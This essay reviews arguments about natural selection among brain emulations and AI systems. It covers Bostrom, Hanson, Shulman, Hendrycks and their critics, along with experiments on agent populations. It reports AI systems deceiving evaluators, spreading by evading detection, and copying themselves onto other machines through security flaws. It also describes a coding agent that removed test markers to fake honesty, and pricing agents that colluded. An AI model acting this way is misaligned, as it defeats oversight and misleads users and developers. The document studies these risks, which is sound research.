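Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for a trait to take over a population. Suppose that 1% of a population has some trait, and that those who have it leave 5% more copies per generation than those who don't. The ratio of those with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The two groups are equal in size when 1.05^*t* = 99, which happens after about 94 generations. After another 94, the trait has spread to 99% of the population. Reaching half would take about 2,350 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if emulations copied themselves every week.

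Rarity at the start gives little protection, because a trait that only one emulation in a million has would spread to half the population in about 283 generations. It matters more whether the 5% advantage lasts that long. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, the most profitable traits might change long before any of them had taken over.

The arithmetic also applies to any other trait, including kindness if it gave an advantage. Bostrom is concerned with two kinds of agent. Eudaemonic agents, from the Greek word for flourishing, keep consciousness and activities that they value for their own sake. Fitness-maximizing agents give up whatever doesn't help them gain resources or make copies of themselves. He describes two ways fitness-maximizing agents might outcompete eudaemonic ones.

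### The mindless outsourcers

In Bostrom's first scenario, neuroscientists learn to isolate single faculties of an emulated mind and connect them to faculties from other minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module that is better at sums than it will ever be. Next it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to scan its goals and make its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and become more common. An emulation that prefers to do its own thinking may enjoy it, but it spends more than its competitors and makes fewer copies of itself.

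The process might end with a rich and busy economy made up of modules that feel nothing. Bostrom compares such a network to a corporation, which most people value only for its effects on the humans involved. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, imagines removing the humans from a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Robots replace the workers, software replaces the inventor and then the chief executive, and banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. Finally, the parents who drove the cars disappear too, and the batteries instead power trucks that carry raw materials to other firms of the same kind. Output could keep growing as long as there were raw materials left to mine.

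Bostrom himself notes that this might not happen. Perhaps a language module works well only with the arithmetic and executive modules that developed alongside it, so that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. He refers to the economics of firms, which began with Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that companies do so much in-house because finding suppliers and agreeing terms on the market has a cost. An emulation would likewise do a task itself whenever explaining it took more effort than doing it. This is a reason to expect some limit to outsourcing, but nobody knows whether a mind that outsourced up to that limit would still be a recognisable person.

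It is also possible that a colony of modules would have experiences of some kind, though David Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement gives little reason to expect this. In his argument, chips do exactly what the neurons they replace did, so the brain's organisation never changes, whereas outsourcing takes that organisation apart. Bostrom says that whether the colony's experiences would be worth having depends on what they were like.

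McCluskey gave reasons for doubt in a later post on Bayesian Investor. He uses X to mean whatever people would hate to lose, such as consciousness or fun. He starts with the case where X disappears in a single step, and asks why anyone would make copies without it. If X can't be observed even in principle, nobody will know whether it has gone. If people care about X only in abstract discussion, they will drop it as soon as it gets in the way, much as people who feared that cameras would steal their souls stopped caring about their souls once they wanted photographs. McCluskey thinks most worry about emulations is of that kind, and takes this as evidence that X matters less to people than they claim.

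That inference seems too quick, because people also neglect their health and friends when work pays well enough, and they often regret it. Selection doesn't require many people to stop caring, either. McCluskey accepts that a few who don't care could out-reproduce the rest, but he sees little harm in this if their copies stay weak or under their owners' control. He worries more about a decline in something like happiness, which is real but hard to measure. The invention of farming may have lowered it for thousands of years, and only unusually strong worldwide agreement could have prevented that.

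McCluskey finds a gradual loss harder to dismiss. Suppose an emulation could double its resources by giving up one millionth of what it valued about itself. After 20 such trades, it would have about a million times the resources and would have lost only 0.002% of what it valued, so refusing would look foolish. Each later trade would look just as good, so the emulation might trade away everything it valued without making an obvious mistake. Real bargains would be less generous, and the doublings would have to stop eventually, but he admits that the incentives still push in the wrong direction.

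He is less worried about timing. He expects the first emulations to have X, and he expects later changes to improve efficiency so little that the fastest emulations would have plenty of time to notice and respond. But if uploading itself removed X, he thinks emulations would multiply too much faster than people for such a late response to work, and only drastic enforcement, started early, would be enough.

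### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, everyone remains conscious. People enjoy jokes, games, sex, friendship and philosophy because the inclination to do such things helped their ancestors, or at least didn't hurt them much. That inclination may not help in the future. Perhaps the most successful emulations will do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve some economic statistic by a tiny amount, and will have hardly any experiences that people today would want.

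Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a milder outcome. The typical emulation works perhaps 12 hours of its subjective day, spends its leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and need never be hungry, dirty or ill. Competition would favour people who like working, and Hanson notes that productive people tend to be happier.

Hanson defended this world in a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called it a "dismal, elitist utopia". They agreed that rules that raised wages a great deal would do so by reducing the number of emulations, but disagreed about whether that would be a loss. Hanson argued that it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, so preventing vast numbers of such lives is a reason against a high-wage policy. Hughes replied that only people who exist have rights, and that limits on copying would make perfect sense.

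The difference is an old one in moral philosophy. If total well-being is what matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. In the wage example, one emulation earning 100 is replaced by 10,000 earning 1 each. If each of them has a life one hundredth as good as the first one's, the total is still a hundred times greater. But if each life is slightly worse than no life at all, every added copy lowers the total.

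Emulations might not reliably report whether their lives are good. An emulation decides before copying itself whether the copy's life will be worth living, and those that decide it will be are the ones that multiply. After enough rounds, nearly every emulation would say its life was good, even if the original judgement had been too optimistic.

Alexander grants that a population selected to enjoy 18-hour workdays would be hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, but objects that the same was true of the contented citizens of *Brave New World*. He also expects employers to go much further than selection. They could give an emulation the effect of a stimulant only in the parts of its brain where this improves concentration. The emulation would have no body to suffer side effects, and there would be a backup in case of mistakes. If employers also controlled its brain's reward centres, they could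 make it want only the next task. Alexander doubts that calling such a worker conscious would mean much.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would miss while concentrating. Those who look after their relationships with colleagues often do better than those who just complete their tasks, and love and sex help sustain relationships. These habits spread because they once helped people compete, so he expects employers to adapt them before considering deleting them. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job, was the sort of person an emulation economy would copy.

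This is a good answer for the early years. In Hanson's scenario, nobody understands brains well enough to adjust them more than slightly, so emulations remain recognisably human, though he thinks they may lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. Bostrom worries about what happens once larger changes become possible, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. Anything kept only because it is useful is also easily lost. An employer who gives breaks because they raise output will give only as many as output requires, and will stop if someone finds a cheaper way to rest a mind.

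McCluskey, in the same post on Bayesian Investor, is less worried about drudgery, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He also thinks the work might end once a civilisation has turned all nearby matter into efficient computers and sent probes everywhere else, since it would then have nothing more to gain by working and could spend its resources on fun. Its minds would still need to be able to enjoy themselves after an extremely long period of competition. Storing the capacity for fun would take very few resources, but selection also acts on small disadvantages. If doing without it gave an advantage of 0.1% per generation, a variant starting at 1% of the population would reach half in about 4,600 generations. McCluskey acknowledges that he could be wrong if selection removes this capacity, or if hostile neighbours make constant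 defence necessary.

### Play as a way of showing off

Some play might survive because it impresses others. A peacock has to be healthy to grow and carry a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health. Bostrom considers whether humour, music or even consciousness could similarly last among machine minds as a sign of quality that weaker competitors couldn't fake.

He gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations would reproduce by copying. Second, emulations might have easier ways to prove themselves. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's statements, not her watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its poetry. Third, a signal that uses a lot of resources may have no value in itself, so even if machine minds did show off, they might do it in ways that gave nobody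 any pleasure. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

The auditors might struggle to assess software copied from brains that nobody understands. But employers could manage without auditors, because a thousand copies of the same lawyer have a track record, and the next copy will start out the same as the others did. Hanson forecasts that emulations will show off less than people do, partly because they will be poorer and partly because they will know one another so well, though he still expects most of them to want romance. Display would be most useful to newcomers with no record and in kinds of work that no copy had done before. That might preserve some music and wit, but it would do little to protect everything else that Bostrom lists.

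### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two ways that eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. Fitness-maximizing agents could gradually obtain the resources that eudaemonic agents live on, until the eudaemonic agents are extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller share of the population and own an ever smaller share of the wealth.

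Which of these happens may depend on how the eudaemonic agents make their living. An emulation that has only its labour to sell cannot pay for hardware once its wage falls below what it needs, but one that owns land or shares can live on the income as long as the law protects its property. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans live on income of this kind. They earn no wages and their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but their total wealth grows fast.

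Suppose eudaemonic agents own 90% of all wealth and increase their holdings by 2% a period, while fitness-maximizing agents own 10% and increase theirs by 10%. After 50 periods, the eudaemonic agents are 2.7 times as rich as at the start, but their share has dropped to about 17%. After 100 periods, they are more than seven times as rich as at the start and own about 0.5%.

Bostrom would still call this a disaster. He compares the fitness-maximizing agents to a fire that consumes matter, space and sunlight that others would have put to better use. The comparison is fair when both groups claim the same limited resources, such as stars that nobody owns yet, because whatever one group takes is gone for the other. It is less fair when the faster group creates wealth that would not otherwise have existed, and Bostrom accepts that unfeeling robots that owned property could on balance be good for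 everyone else if they added enough to total wealth.

### Superorganisms

The competitors discussed so far have mostly been individuals, each looking after itself and its own copies. Carl Shulman argued that they would lose to superorganisms, groups whose members would be willing to die for shared aims.

A superorganism's first advantage would be that it could copy a rested worker for a short job and then delete the copy. Its members would accept deletion, while self-concerned copies would try to escape. The group could also run experiments that would be impossible with self-concerned people. It might teach a million copies of one worker in different ways, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulated brain that resembled drugs or surgery, even though most of these changes would leave the copy ill or confused.

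A superorganism could also keep its copies loyal by deleting them before their values drifted apart. It could take one saved state, test it exhaustively, and watch how it behaved in staged situations. It would then use only copies of that state, deleting each one after a short time and replacing it with a fresh copy.

Shulman thought some people already hold views that would make them suitable. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's backup as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might willingly die for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish emulation would have some reason to become more like this, because if she were about to make two copies and cared equally about both, she would prefer them to care about each other.

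In a perfectly competitive market, a small gain in productivity would be enough to drive out everyone else. Suppose that ordinary emulations earn exactly what their hardware costs, and a superorganism appears whose members produce 5% more per hour. It can cut its prices by nearly 5% and still break even. At those prices, ordinary emulations can pay only about 95% of their hardware costs. But if they had been earning 10% above their costs, the same price cut would still leave them almost 5% to spare, so Shulman's conclusion depends on emulations earning practically nothing above their costs.

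Shulman also gave a military example in which either of two powers can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's members. A population of self-concerned individuals would not attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. He thought a superorganism might, since it already deletes and replaces its members every day. A group cut to a tenth of its size needs fewer than four doublings to recover. If he is right, the threat of retaliation, which has discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other, would deter superorganisms much less.

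But a superorganism whose members are indifferent to death would still have other reasons for restraint. Retaliation would destroy hardware, power stations and factories along with the members, and the survivors would have to rebuild them before making new copies. Shulman assumes that the spoils of war would cover the rebuilding, although the first strike would already have destroyed the enemy they were supposed to come from.

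In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that the groups would grow so large. Winning organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. The cells of a body cooperate better than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. As the parts of a big system adapt to local conditions, their values tend to drift apart, and detecting and correcting the drift might take a lot of resources. Shulman proposed resetting the copies to deal with drift, but Hanson thought this would sacrifice a great deal of innovation. Copies that spend months at different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A single template that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist.

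Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains without any special loyalty. An emulation could agree in advance that its copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay to live. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations will be temporary copies, started for a short task and ended afterwards, and that they will think of this as choosing not to remember part of their lives. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Both men expect emulations to accept deletion on a vast scale, but they disagree about how large the loyal groups would become. Hanson allows that they might be somewhat larger than organisations are now. Experience with human institutions supports his view, although none of them could staff itself with identical copies of its most trusted member.

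Whoever controlled the template could benefit considerably. A superorganism that owned a valuable skill could limit the number of copies, like the company that stops at 2,500, without needing a court to enforce the limit. Superorganisms competing with each other might not be able to show such restraint. Shulman feared that a group that fell slightly behind could drop below subsistence, so it would adopt any change to its members' minds that raised output, even one that risked insanity or a change of values. He also thought that loyal copies could police an agreement to end the competition.

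### How free copying would have to be

The collapse of wages to near the cost of hardware depends on the strongest assumptions. Copying must be fast, cheap and legal, lenders must be able to recover their money, and sellers of each kind of labour must compete. Hanson says strong global coordination could prevent the collapse, but only with a great deal of surveillance. In his debate with Hughes, he found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times the unregulated level (from $1 a year to $10, in his example), because the more the rules raised wages, the more anyone could gain by evading them.

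In the square-root example, keeping the wage at 10 instead of 1 would mean allowing 100 copies instead of 10,000. Hanson meant this when he said that high wages would prevent the vast majority of emulations from existing. The trade-off depends on how quickly the value of an extra worker falls as copies are added. If the wage were instead 100 divided by the number of copies, a limit of 10 copies would keep it at 10, and unrestricted copying would stop at 100.

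Selection can occur without a collapse in wages. A variant that makes 5% more copies than the rest takes over in the same number of generations whether everyone is rich or poor, and a group that saves more will increase its share of wealth even in a comfortable society. Limiting the total number of emulations would therefore raise wages but not stop selection, since all the permitted emulations might be copies of one person. Hanson pointed out that stopping selection would also require a strict limit on how often any single individual could be copied.

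## Does natural selection act on AI systems that are not copies of people?

Nobody has made an emulation of a person yet, but companies already run huge numbers of AI systems that are not copies of people, and customers choose some of them over others. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this is enough for natural selection to start, and that it will tend to spread systems that deceive people, gain power and resist replacement. His main critics accept that AI systems can evolve this way but dispute which kinds of system selection would favor.

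### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, begins with Lewontin's three conditions for selection. AI systems vary because an army, a corporation and a person looking for an assistant want different things from them. Hendrycks thinks many useful systems will probably spread and improve side by side, as they do now. Someone who instead expects a single AI to leap ahead of all the others overnight would deny that AI systems will vary, since one system is not a population.

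Traits also carry over from one system to the next. Developers modify old models, imitate their rivals and train new models on data that earlier ones produced. Even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. Hendrycks uses web browsers to show that inheritance doesn't require reproduction. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer with features such as tabs, and Microsoft later built a new browser on the same underlying technology.

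The remaining condition for natural selection is that some variants spread faster than others. Being useful helps an AI spread, but an AI that only seems useful will spread just as well if buyers can't tell the difference. Similarly, the people who train AIs reward answers they believe are true, including some that are false. Being hard to remove also helps. If a firm owns one system that anyone can switch off and another that runs half of its daily operations, the second will probably last longer, even if nobody designed it to protect itself and it doesn't want anything.

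Hendrycks also considers how competition affects the limits that companies set on their AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents may seldom break the law, but they can do so whenever it is profitable, so on average they earn more. Other firms then copy the rival or lose business. He expects the same pressure to make firms check their AIs less and less, and eventually let AIs design their successors. A generation of AIs might then last minutes, and people would have little influence over which variants survived.

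Evolution has also produced kindness. Animals often help their relatives and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either tendency would protect people from far more capable AIs, which would not be our relatives and would eventually need little from us.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually broadly, for behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. He says that an AI that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts an AI that helps to create a company so complicated that only AIs can run it. This definition covers a lot of software, and arguably even a combine harvester, since it replaced farm workers. But the catastrophes Hendrycks fears, in which AIs outwit the people trying to switch them off, involve selfishness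 in a more ordinary sense. He needs a reason to think that selection for the broad kind of selfishness would lead to the ordinary kind.

### The arithmetic of selection and correction

Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that selection doesn't depend on genes. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that an individual has, and *w* the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

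Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of successors and Δ*z* is the difference between an individual and its successors. The first term measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers everything that alters the trait as it passes on, such as a developer retraining a model to stop it lying.

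Suppose that 20% of the agents in use deceive their users, and that they each leave 10% more successors than honest agents. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share to 21.6% after one generation. If developers also corrected 5% of the deceptive agents' successors, the share would be 20.5%. If they corrected 10%, it would fall to 19.4%. To stop deception from spreading while it was still rare, they would have to correct at least one in eleven of the deceptive agents' successors.

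The equation holds for any population by definition, so it can't show whether deceptive agents leave more successors or how many of them developers would catch. Most of the dispute about Hendrycks's argument concerns these two empirical questions.

### What is selected

The answers also depend on what is spreading, because selection could act on a model, the software around it, the way developers train it, or the firms that use it.

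| What varies | How its traits carry over | What determines its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Developers copy them exactly or adjust them to make a new version | Which models developers release and customers choose |
| Agent configurations, the prompts, tools and code around a model | Users copy and edit them, and so can other agents | Success at a task, cost and popularity |
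| Training methods | Developers reuse their own methods and imitate their rivals' | Which methods produce the best-performing models |
| Firms | Staff, habits and policies last from one product to the next | Profit, investment, regulation and lawsuits |

A company may run a million copies of one model, but if their weights are identical, selection has no variation to act on. Selection on weights happens only between different models, and a leading developer releases a limited number of those each year. A trait with a 5% advantage would need 94 major releases to spread from 1% of the models to half, and no family of commercial language models has had nearly that many. Large advantages can spread much faster, since customers may abandon a poor model within weeks, but small ones have had little time to affect selection between models.

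Configurations can change much more quickly, because somebody can copy and edit a prompt in minutes. A new configuration can also change an agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want risk assessments to cover the whole system around a model, including whether that system has the parts it would need to evolve.

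Hendrycks's best historical evidence concerns training methods. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. It would easily have beaten Deep Blue, and the same method mastered Go, but people could not read its reasons for a move. Language models later picked up abilities that their developers had not planned, including some dangerous ones. Each method spread because it worked better than an older, more transparent one. Under competition, developers gave up transparency that people valued, but none of these programs succeeded by deceiving anyone or seeking power.

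Selection among firms can work against selection among models. A careless firm might take customers from a careful one while selling only obedient models, so its careless habits would spread without any change in the models' dispositions. If customers punished carelessness, the careful firm's habits would spread instead.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also distinguishes selection pressure from competition. Two trading programs that never change can compete for years, but no trait spreads unless someone replaces the loser with something more like the winner. The report also distinguishes undesirable dispositions from undesirable capabilities, but notes that the two may not be fully independent. For example, a buyer who wants an agent that negotiates well could end up with one that bluffs more readily.

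### The comparison with domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. People have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. To argue that AIs will evolve, he relies on Lewontin's definition, which includes breeding. To predict that they will be selfish, he appeals to animals that nobody bred: lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that lay eggs in other birds' nests. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect the definition, but they think it is crucial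 for predicting how AIs will behave.

Biologists commonly call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass it easily, because people decide which models to build, test and release, and try to remove those that deceive their users or grab power. GPT-5, for example, came from such decisions, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

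Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development resembles ordinary evolution closely enough to support predictions based on it. Most animals inherit their traits from one or two parents, but AI companies borrow freely from their competitors. Mutations are usually small and random, while an engineer can completely redesign a system with a good idea of what will happen. Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in holding that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The most important one here is whether someone with foresight makes the selections.

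Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" AIs can be dangerous. Some people have bred dogs to be vicious, and an army could likewise select the AIs that were best at killing while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Their objection is only that selection by people does not favour selfishness by default.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition doesn't change this. Airlines compete hard for passengers, but flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious failures in Pan Am's security, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They say nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards.

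Boudry and Friederich admit that an engineer can list the main ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways and nobody fully understands how it works. But they point out that breeders didn't know how genes worked either. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes became poisonous, but the breeders' choices were not blind just because they didn't understand the mechanism.

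The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Plane crashes are obvious and kill the airline's own customers, but if an AI flatters its user or misleads someone on its owner's behalf, the buyer may not notice the harm, or may profit from it. Customers' choices would make AI safer only if customers could recognise unsafe systems and had reason to avoid them.

### When buyers choose the wrong traits

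Two biologists and a computer scientist, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defended the evolutionary worry in their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. The difference is much like that between domestication and going feral. The three think breeding AIs could go wrong too.

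Their first reason is that the company that trains an AI isn't the only one selecting it. The company may prefer an obedient model, but a social media platform may then choose the version that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal may choose the version best at getting past filters. Later selection can bring back traits that the company removed. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes produced great variety instead of a single selfish type. He compares an AI designed to hold people's attention to a cigarette, because any harm it does comes from people pursuing profit, not from blind evolution.

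That is a good reply to the prediction of power-hungry machines, but it leaves much of the broader worry about competition unanswered. Competition among tobacco companies can spread a product that kills its users, even though cigarettes have no desires. If the most profitable AIs are bad for people, they could likewise crowd out better ones even while people control every copy.

OpenAI's experience with its GPT-4o model in 2025 gives some support to both sides. That April, the company withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had become hard to remove because people liked it, which could happen without the model trying to survive. Yet OpenAI had also reversed the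 flattering update in less than a week, which resembles selective breeding.

Müller and his co-authors also object that breeders mostly select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AIs for intelligence, and people can control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. The example shows that more ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about an agent that can write software, spend money and send messages.

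Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing it, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses after release. Müller and his co-authors add that more useful systems may be harder to control, which would give buyers a reason to accept less control.

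A more serious difficulty arises if some systems are better than others at passing tests. Suppose deceptive agents would leave 10% more successors than honest ones if nobody interfered, but developers catch and discard half of them. They would then leave only 0.55 successors for every one an honest agent leaves, and would soon disappear. Now suppose a few of them have an inherited trait that reduces the chance of detection to 5%. Those few would leave 1.045 successors for every one an honest agent leaves, so they would multiply while developers kept discarding the rest. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but let resistant strains spread.

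Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that understands how developers choose and behaves well to pass. They reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selfishness to evolve gradually by natural selection, each generation would have to become a little more selfish without the developers ever responding effectively. This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's prediction. It does not rule out an AI that acquires hidden aims in some other way, as they admit, and it is weaker against deception that involves no aims. A model can learn to give answers that examiners like without any long-term plan, and repeated selection could strengthen this habit.

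Boudry thinks the evidence so far favours the breeders. Developers retrain models when they notice deception, and newer models score better on tests of alignment, the extent to which an AI's behaviour matches what people intended. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. The improvement is evidence against the claim that competition must make AIs worse. But test scores would rise whether models became more honest or just better at passing the tests, so we can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

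### If AI systems copied themselves

Everyone in this debate agrees that blind selection among capable AIs would be dangerous. If AIs copied themselves with variations and competed for computing time and money, those hardest to switch off would spread whether or not anyone wanted them.

Very simple programs have already evolved in roughly this way. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared. They were much shorter than the original program because they used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Other programs evolved resistance, and further parasites then exploited the first ones. Ray had not chosen any of these traits. Tierra shows how easily blind selection can produce selfish software, but it does not show how capable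 AIs would behave, because its programs did not understand their situation and never left a closed environment.

More recently, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Pan and colleagues (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could set up a working copy of themselves on a computer. Müller and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2026 experiment in which models copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but are concerned that it removes one obstacle to evolution outside human control. Selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that they passed on.

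Boudry thinks that a self-copying AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or because someone releases it, and agrees that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour copies that were harder to remove. But he expects something like the decades-long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which attackers gain temporary advantages and defenders catch up. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely exterminate their prey, with the exception of early humans, who hunted some large animals to extinction. The exception is important because those humans were much more intelligent than their prey. Boudry replies that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people, but this helps only if the domesticated ones are about as capable and remain obedient.

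Boudry and Friederich give another reason to doubt that blind evolution will take over. AIs much more intelligent than people would presumably redesign themselves deliberately instead of waiting for random changes, so natural selection might matter less as intelligence increased. But selection could still act on a population of such AIs. If a thousand AIs each planned their own improvements but could not agree on limits, the ones whose plans gained the most resources would become more common. Their foresight would make the variation less random, but none of them would control the overall result.

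### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Experiments in this area involve three different processes. Training changes a single model. Interaction can produce new behaviour among agents that don't change. Selection, the process Hendrycks's argument depends on, changes which variants make up a population over several generations.

El and Zou (2025) studied training in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians, or social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

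They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, politicians or stories for each market. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons with the original models. The trained models also behaved worse in most respects, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The second kind of training raised the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, when the figure in the original article was at least 78.

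The size of the effect is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen after a different kind of training. Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. Misleading pitches by Llama rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

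El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that the training made the model more persuasive, but El and Zou did not test whether people would have rejected the false claims if they could have checked them.

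The experiment supports the reply that buyers can reward harmful traits without meaning to. It doesn't show evolution, because each model went through a single round of training and no population of models competed over time. It also gives an example of domestication, because OpenAI's system rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train one of the company's models the same way. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

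Interaction alone can also lead to results that customers would dislike. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices considerably. The agents were the same at the end as at the beginning, so selection played no part in the result. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together during a test, which is also evidence of coordination rather than selection.

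*Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment that did involve selection. Twelve agents played a game in which each could give away some of its resources, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave. Agents could see how generous their partners had been to others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, populations based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative and ended up richer than those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ended up richer than those based on GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

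The agents inherited strategies written in words, while the models' weights stayed the same. Even when survival depended only on wealth, selection spread generosity in some populations and not in others. Generosity could spread because agents that gave nothing got a bad reputation. Hendrycks expects this kind of reciprocity to fail between AIs and people, but the experiment does not test his reason for expecting this, because its agents were equally powerful and had something to offer each other. The models are also now several generations old.

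The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to repeated selection of AI agents for useful work. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code. The system picks an agent, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds that version to the archive if it works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. Again, the language model's weights did not change.

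In a further trial, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used software tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims. The test had rewarded the agent for seeming honest, much as Hendrycks predicted, but the researchers noticed because they could read the changes to its code. Boudry regards the project as domestication, since people chose the programming problems and no agent reproduced outside the laboratory. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because the agents improve the ability they use to make their successors.

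None of these experiments measures how a harmful trait would spread among commercial agents while customers chose between them and developers tried to remove the trait. Such a trial would need to record how many successors each variant left and how often developers corrected the trait, the two quantities in the Price equation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that this should be easier than it is with animals, because researchers could observe many generations of agents in the time one generation of animals takes.

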